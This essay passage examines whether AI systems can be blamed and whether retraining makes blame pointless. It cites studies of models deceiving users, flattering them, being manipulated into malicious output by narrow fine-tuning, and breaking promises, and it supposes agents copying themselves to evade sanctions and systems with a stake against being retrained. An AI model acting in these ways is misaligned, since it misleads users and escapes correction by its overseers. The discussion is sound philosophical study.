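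In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard (2021) concentrates on answerability. He finds it implausible that a machine's behaviour expresses an underlying character, and thinks that often nobody deserves punishment for the harm a machine does. But designers could build devices that recognise a demand for an answer and respond to it. People refused a loan or parole by an algorithm often can't find out why, and Tigard thinks this leaves them cut off from what happens to them. He doesn't claim that a device could be answerable in the full human sense, or that people must hold devices responsible in this way.

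Tigard doubts that machines can be responsible in the sense that Altehenger and colleagues defend. They disagree partly about how much "character" requires. For Altehenger and colleagues, it requires only a stable set of goals, which a taxi can have without a personality.

### Uneven abilities

Dividing responsibility into kinds suits language models better than a single score does. The chatbot's two scores for moral capacity average 5, which describes neither how it gives advice nor how it behaves when a test rewards cheating. Chatbots already recognise a request for reasons and respond to it, an ability Tigard hoped designers would build. It is less clear whether they have the stable goals that attributability needs, because many of their moral verdicts changed when researchers retold the same story from another point of view. Accountability depends on regard for other people, and researchers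 disagree about whether a model can have any.

But Shoemaker's kinds of responsibility don't remove the unevenness, because a model's abilities also vary within each kind. Its answers may be reliable about hotels but not about its own reasoning. Driving licences have separate categories for motorcycles, cars and lorries, and someone can hold one without the others. A verdict on a chatbot would similarly need categories for tasks as well as for kinds of responsibility, and a new version of the model might need testing again.

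People's abilities also vary from one setting to another, as Vargas allows, but they tend to go together in familiar ways. If a colleague can explain why a broken promise hurt someone, it is reasonable to expect her to take her own promises seriously. A user can't rely on the same inference with a model, because the late version of o3 described breaking its promise as a deception and broke it anyway.

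For now, it is more useful to ask what a chatbot is answerable for than how responsible it is overall, because users can check some of its explanations more easily than others. If a user asks why it recommended a distant hotel and it says the closer ones have no step-free access, she can call them to check. She has no similar way to check its explanation for dropping a correct answer when she sounded annoyed.

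## Whether direct modification makes blaming AI pointless

When a chatbot drops a correct answer because its user sounded annoyed, the user can tell it off, as she might tell off a friend who always gives in. The chatbot's developer can also retrain it, which nobody can do to the friend. Forward-looking theories justify blame as a means to an end, so blame may have no purpose if there is a better means to the same end. If so, these theories imply that blaming AI is unjustified, however well a chatbot understands reasons.

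### Blame as a dominated tool

A dominated tool is a means of correction that some alternative matches in every relevant respect and beats in at least one. An out-of-date map is a dominated tool if the shop sells the new edition at the same price. The argument against blaming AI is then:

1. Only the improvement of its target can justify blame.
2. Nobody has a good reason to use a dominated tool.
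3. For AI systems, blame is a dominated tool, because developers can retrain them.
4. So nobody has a good reason to blame AI systems.

The argument doesn't undermine blaming humans, since nobody can directly remove a person's disposition to lie. It applies even to theorists who want blame to foster moral agency and not just good behaviour, if training on explanations can make a model more open to moral reasons.

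In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) thinks people can pursue the worthwhile aims of responsibility practices without holding AI systems responsible. Developers can add data and training until a system's risks are acceptable, and restrict its use until then.

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue for the stronger conclusion that only humans should count as moral agents. Their argument assumes that people hold one another responsible in order to maintain or improve society. A civil servant's dislike of losing her job or liberty is permanent. Developers can make an AI system respond to penalties, but they, an operator or a hacker can just as easily remove that response. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders have proposed modifying, isolating or deleting programs that misbehave.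 Schmitz and Bryson compare this to swatting a fly, which nobody regards as holding the fly responsible.

They argue that penalties don't reliably work on AI, whereas according to the dominance argument, blame may work but something else works better. They also demand a lot by requiring a guaranteed response to penalties. A man with a month to live may not care about his job or a long prison sentence, but his colleagues can still hold him responsible for stealing from them.

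### A worked comparison

Suppose, using invented figures, that a pharmacy chain's chatbot has 10,000 conversations a month, and in 500 of them it frightens a customer into buying vitamins she doesn't need. One in ten of these customers notices and tells it off. The company could also retrain the chatbot.

| | A customer's reproach | Retraining by the company |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Stops the pressure in 80 of every 100 conversations in which a customer objects | Prevents 70 of every 100 cases |
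| Persistence | Until the conversation ends | Until the company replaces the model |
| Reach | One conversation | Every conversation |
| Side effects | 5 customers a month don't hear about vitamins they do need | 100 customers a month don't |
| Cost | A minute of the customer's time | £20,000 |
| Access | Any customer, at once | The company, after two months' work |

Customers reproach the AI 50 times a month, and 40 of those reproaches work, which protects 480 people in a year. Retraining protects 350 people a month, or 3,500 in the ten months after it is ready. If missing a useful vitamin is as bad as buying a useless one, the side effects reduce these totals to 420 and 2,500, so retraining does about six times as much good.

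Direct modification still isn't better than blame in every respect here, because blame is more reliable, has fewer side effects, costs less and is available to more people. A fire engine can put out far bigger fires than a bucket of water, but someone whose curtains have just caught fire has good reason to use the bucket.

Customers can also keep objecting after the retraining. The chatbot would still pressure 150 people a month, of whom 15 would notice and 12 would get it to stop, for a total of 120 people over ten months. Reproaches would protect another 80 in the two months before the new version is ready. Blame would therefore help 200 people whom retraining alone would not help.

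The company's own staff, however, have an option that probably does dominate scolding the chatbot. They can add a line to its standing instructions telling it not to exaggerate health risks to sell vitamins. Suppose the line works as often as a reproach and has no more side effects in each conversation. It takes about as long to write as a single reproach, and it covers every later conversation. But adding it doesn't change the model's weights, and if the line explains why the exaggeration is wrong, it gives the chatbot a reason. Instructing the chatbot beforehand is better here than reproaching it afterwards, as is usually true with people too.

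### How well retraining works

Recent experiments suggest that developers can correct many faults quickly but seldom completely. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception, sycophancy and leaking private information, in small open models. In each attempt, an agent designed a training method and used it to train a model for about half an hour on one processor. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid human researchers $150 an hour.

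For all ten failures, the top-ranked method improved the model's score on a test the agents had never tried to optimise for. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But a large improvement can still leave much of the fault. In two runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23 and 29 per cent of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. If a model wrongly gave in to users 40 times in 100, closing 29 per cent of the gap would still leave it giving in about 28 times.

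In a separate trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, they raised its score on a behavioural audit to 65 per cent using roughly 2,400 examples. The released model, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. The agents' result is impressive for so little data, though the audit covered only the ten failures they were trying to fix.

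How long such corrections last is unknown. Companies train their models repeatedly, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also didn't compare retraining with reproach, so the experiment can't show how much better retraining is.

### Side effects

Correcting one fault can make another worse. Chen and colleagues therefore had the agents in the Opus trial work on all ten failures together, and rejected any method that made one of the failures significantly worse. They also rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests or more likely to detect that it was being tested. In the main experiment, agents that tried to improve the score on only one test produced no improvement that carried over to other tests.

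Training on a narrow task can also have much broader effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious advice or declared that AI should enslave humans, even in conversations unrelated to programming. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did.

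When Betley and colleagues changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broad misbehaviour didn't appear. The code was the same, so the model had apparently learned from the deception in the original examples as well as from the code. The original training made the model worse, not better, but the result shows why a developer can't assume that training on a few examples will change only the behaviour in those examples.

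A group at OpenAI later found that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model damaged in this way. So further retraining can repair some of the side effects of earlier retraining, if someone notices them.

Reproach has side effects too. A chatbot may become so apologetic that it withdraws good advice along with bad, but the damage usually ends with the conversation. Retraining's reach across copies isn't purely an advantage, because it spreads mistakes as widely as improvements.

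### What complaints add

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively. The update had done well in the company's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI thought one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the influence of the signal that limited flattery. Users complained and posted examples online. Within days OpenAI had changed the standing instructions and then restored the previous version of the model.

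Developers can't fix a fault they don't know about, so direct modification can't make complaints pointless if it relies on them to reveal faults. Suppose that, without complaints, the pharmacy company would have discovered its chatbot's sales tactics in an audit six months later. If complaints reveal the tactics at once, retraining starts six months sooner and protects another 2,100 customers.

Complaining to a company isn't the same as blaming its chatbot. Altehenger and Menges count reprogramming by a supervisor who has read the reproaches as one way for blame to change a system. That would make retraining part of how blame works rather than an alternative to it. But the supervisor, not the system, understands the reproach. Suppose a woman shouts at a dog for digging up her roses, and its owner overhears and mends the fence. Her anger had a good effect by influencing the owner, and a polite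 note to him would probably have worked just as well.

Altehenger and Menges also imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. A diner who objects aloud shows the customers kept waiting that someone is on their side, which reprogramming the robot overnight can't do. Retraining may also leave the victims of a mistake dissatisfied. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, warn of a "satisfaction gap" if the law's treatment of AI doesn't meet the public's expectations about punishment, and call for research into how best to satisfy victims. Gogoshin is less worried. She thinks people should resist the desire for retribution, and points out that apologies from human wrongdoers often don't satisfy anyone either.

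### When nobody can retrain the system

The comparison assumes that a company is able and willing to retrain its system. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) discusses AI agents for which this may not be true. An agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could keep running after its owner dies. Another might combine a model from one company with fine-tuning by a second and data from a third, so it isn't clear who should correct it. An agent under sanctions might copy itself and get new credentials, much as some business owners close an indebted company and open another under a new name.

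Retraining does not help someone such an agent has harmed, but blame may not help much either. Leibo and colleagues suggest letting courts sanction the agent itself, for example by seizing its funds. They compare this to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship when its owner is out of reach, whether or not anyone resents the ship.

### A pill for liars

If retraining were instead free, without side effects and available to every user, blaming an AI system might have no advantage over retraining it. That could mean that AI systems are unfit to be blamed, or only that blaming them is pointless.

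Suppose Ravi has been lying to his business partner, Helen, about their accounts. On Tuesday a pharmacy starts selling a cheap, harmless pill that makes people honest within an hour. If Ravi is willing to take it, Helen has a better way to prevent further lies than reproaching him. But it is hard to believe that he was a fit target of blame on Monday and stopped being one when the pill went on sale. He understands the accusation as well as he did before, and a reproach would still work on him.

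Forward-looking theories can also count Ravi as a fit target for blame when there is a better way to improve him. Arneson's and Jefferson's definitions depend on whether blame can improve someone, not on whether something else would do it better. Ravi would stop being a fit target only on a theory that requires blame to be the *best* way of improving him.

If Ravi keeps putting off taking the pill, Helen can blame him for that too, and her reproach may finally persuade him to take it. Likewise, public criticism may persuade a company to retrain its chatbot.

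Once Ravi has taken the pill, blaming him can't make him any more honest, so on a strict reading of Arneson's definition he is no longer responsible. Remorse can produce the same odd result without a pill. If the driver who hit a cyclist while texting is already so remorseful that blame can't improve their behavior, then on the same reading the driver is no longer responsible either.

In some workplaces, something else already seems to work better than blame. Gogoshin quotes Bruce Waller on how aviation came to treat errors as signs of problems in the whole system rather than of one person's negligence. Workers then reported small errors, which could be fixed before they led to disasters. Waller thinks people should give up moral responsibility altogether, but the example shows only that blame can get in the way of safety, not that a pilot who flies drunk is the wrong kind of thing to blame.

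The Gradient's essay on military robots makes a similar distinction. Designers could build a robot that corrects itself when people punish it, or one that does so as soon as they tell it that it has done wrong. The second robot might still deserve punishment, according to the essay, but nobody would need to punish it.

Even a successful dominance argument would therefore show only that blaming AI is inexpedient, so a forward-looking theorist can't use it to answer the overextension objection. If the theory implies that a spam filter is a fit target of blame, the filter remains one even if an engineer could reprogram it and nobody needs to blame it.

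### Whether designers take away control

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, gives a different reason for exempting machines from blame. He argues that a machine doesn't have the control that responsibility requires, because its designers have decided what it wants. If he is right, machines are unfit for blame and not just poor candidates for it.

Courtenage imagines a man, X, who secretly arranges for another man, Y, to harm a third. If X only limits the options, so that Y can steal from the victim or ruin his reputation but can't leave him alone, Y may still be responsible, because he may really want to do what he does. If X plants in Y the desire to harm the victim, Y is not responsible. Courtenage thinks designing a machine is like planting a desire. He doesn't think adding randomness to the machine's choices would free it, since its designers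 also decided that it should follow the random result. He doesn't think letting it rewrite its own code would free it either, because it would judge each change by the goals they gave it. Companies have designers too, but their human members can bring their own values to the company's decisions.

The point about rewriting seems to apply to people as well. A woman who decides to become less selfish judges her selfishness by standards her upbringing helped form. Courtenage accepts that people can be free enough to be responsible despite their teachers' influence. He also allows that a machine might be responsible if its design were weak enough, though he doesn't say how weak. His example is a robot whose only instructions are to make people happy by being happy itself and to learn from them how to do so.

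Language models may be closer to this than the face-recognition systems he discusses, because developers give them broad values and expect them to use judgement. Developers also often fail to get the behaviour they want, but that failure doesn't give the model control. If a hypnotist tries to make a man love opera and accidentally makes him hate his sister, the man didn't choose the hatred any more than he would have chosen the love of opera.

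A forward-looking theorist can question whether this kind of control matters. If blame can be justified in a deterministic world, where genes and parents help cause what people do, it isn't obvious why an engineer's plan should excuse a machine.

The possibility of *future* rewriting threatens control even less. A developer who could retrain a chatbot but leaves it alone is in the same position as Black in Frankfurt's example, who never had to interfere with Jones. But if an employee secretly changes the chatbot's instructions so that it overcharges pensioners, she is the one to blame for the overcharging. In practice, though, a pensioner usually can't tell whether anyone has interfered.

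When someone can rewrite an AI system, others do have a person to hold answerable for what it does, such as the professor whose agent made a promise to a student. Baum and colleagues compare the professor's position to strict liability in law, which doesn't depend on intention or negligence.

### Moral limits on rewriting

People can already alter one another's minds directly, though crudely, with drugs and surgery. They seldom do this to liars. Even if a pill could reliably make Ravi honest, it would be wrong for Helen to slip it into his coffee. So people rely on blame partly for moral reasons, and not only because they lack the means to edit one another's minds. If similar moral limits apply to rewriting AI systems, retraining will not always be an acceptable alternative to blame, even when it works better.

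One possible limit on direct modification is the system's own interests. If the system could suffer, or had a stake in keeping its values, modifying it might harm it. Altehenger and Menges doubt that blame harms AI systems, but they avoid claiming that such systems have no moral status.

The needs of people who depend on a system also limit how freely it can be modified or deleted. Leibo and colleagues describe a family that talks for decades to a "generative ghost" of a dead relative, an AI trained on her diaries, messages and videos. Deleting the ghost could harm the family even if the ghost feels nothing. Some people who regard a chatbot as a romantic partner already experience the withdrawal of an old model as something like a death, because a new model may respond very differently to the same chat history. Retraining a model could affect them in the same way.

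Leibo and colleagues distinguish owning an AI system from being its guardian. An owner can usually alter or destroy her property as she likes, but a guardian has to act for the benefit of whoever is in her care. The ghost's guardian would have no right to retrain it to sell insurance, though an owner could.

The limits that come from attachment are weaker than the one that protects Ravi, because the family could agree to the change on the ghost's behalf. Companies also have a commercial interest in encouraging attachment. Leibo and colleagues think regulators should try to reduce the conflicts that attachment causes between people, not protect the AI's supposed feelings. A company shouldn't be able to avoid correcting a manipulative AI companion by pointing out how much users love it.

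Respect for the system as a moral agent would be a stronger limit. If a chatbot could understand an accusation as well as Ravi can and answer it honestly, rewriting its values without hearing that answer would start to resemble drugging his coffee. Developers would then have the most reason to argue with the systems best suited to blame before retraining them. This isn't a strong objection to retraining today's chatbots, because they give in too easily to unfounded criticism. Developers of a more capable system would still have to protect its users, but they could take it offline before deciding whether to rewrite it. Hospitals do something similar when they suspend a surgeon who may be dangerous and hear her side afterwards.
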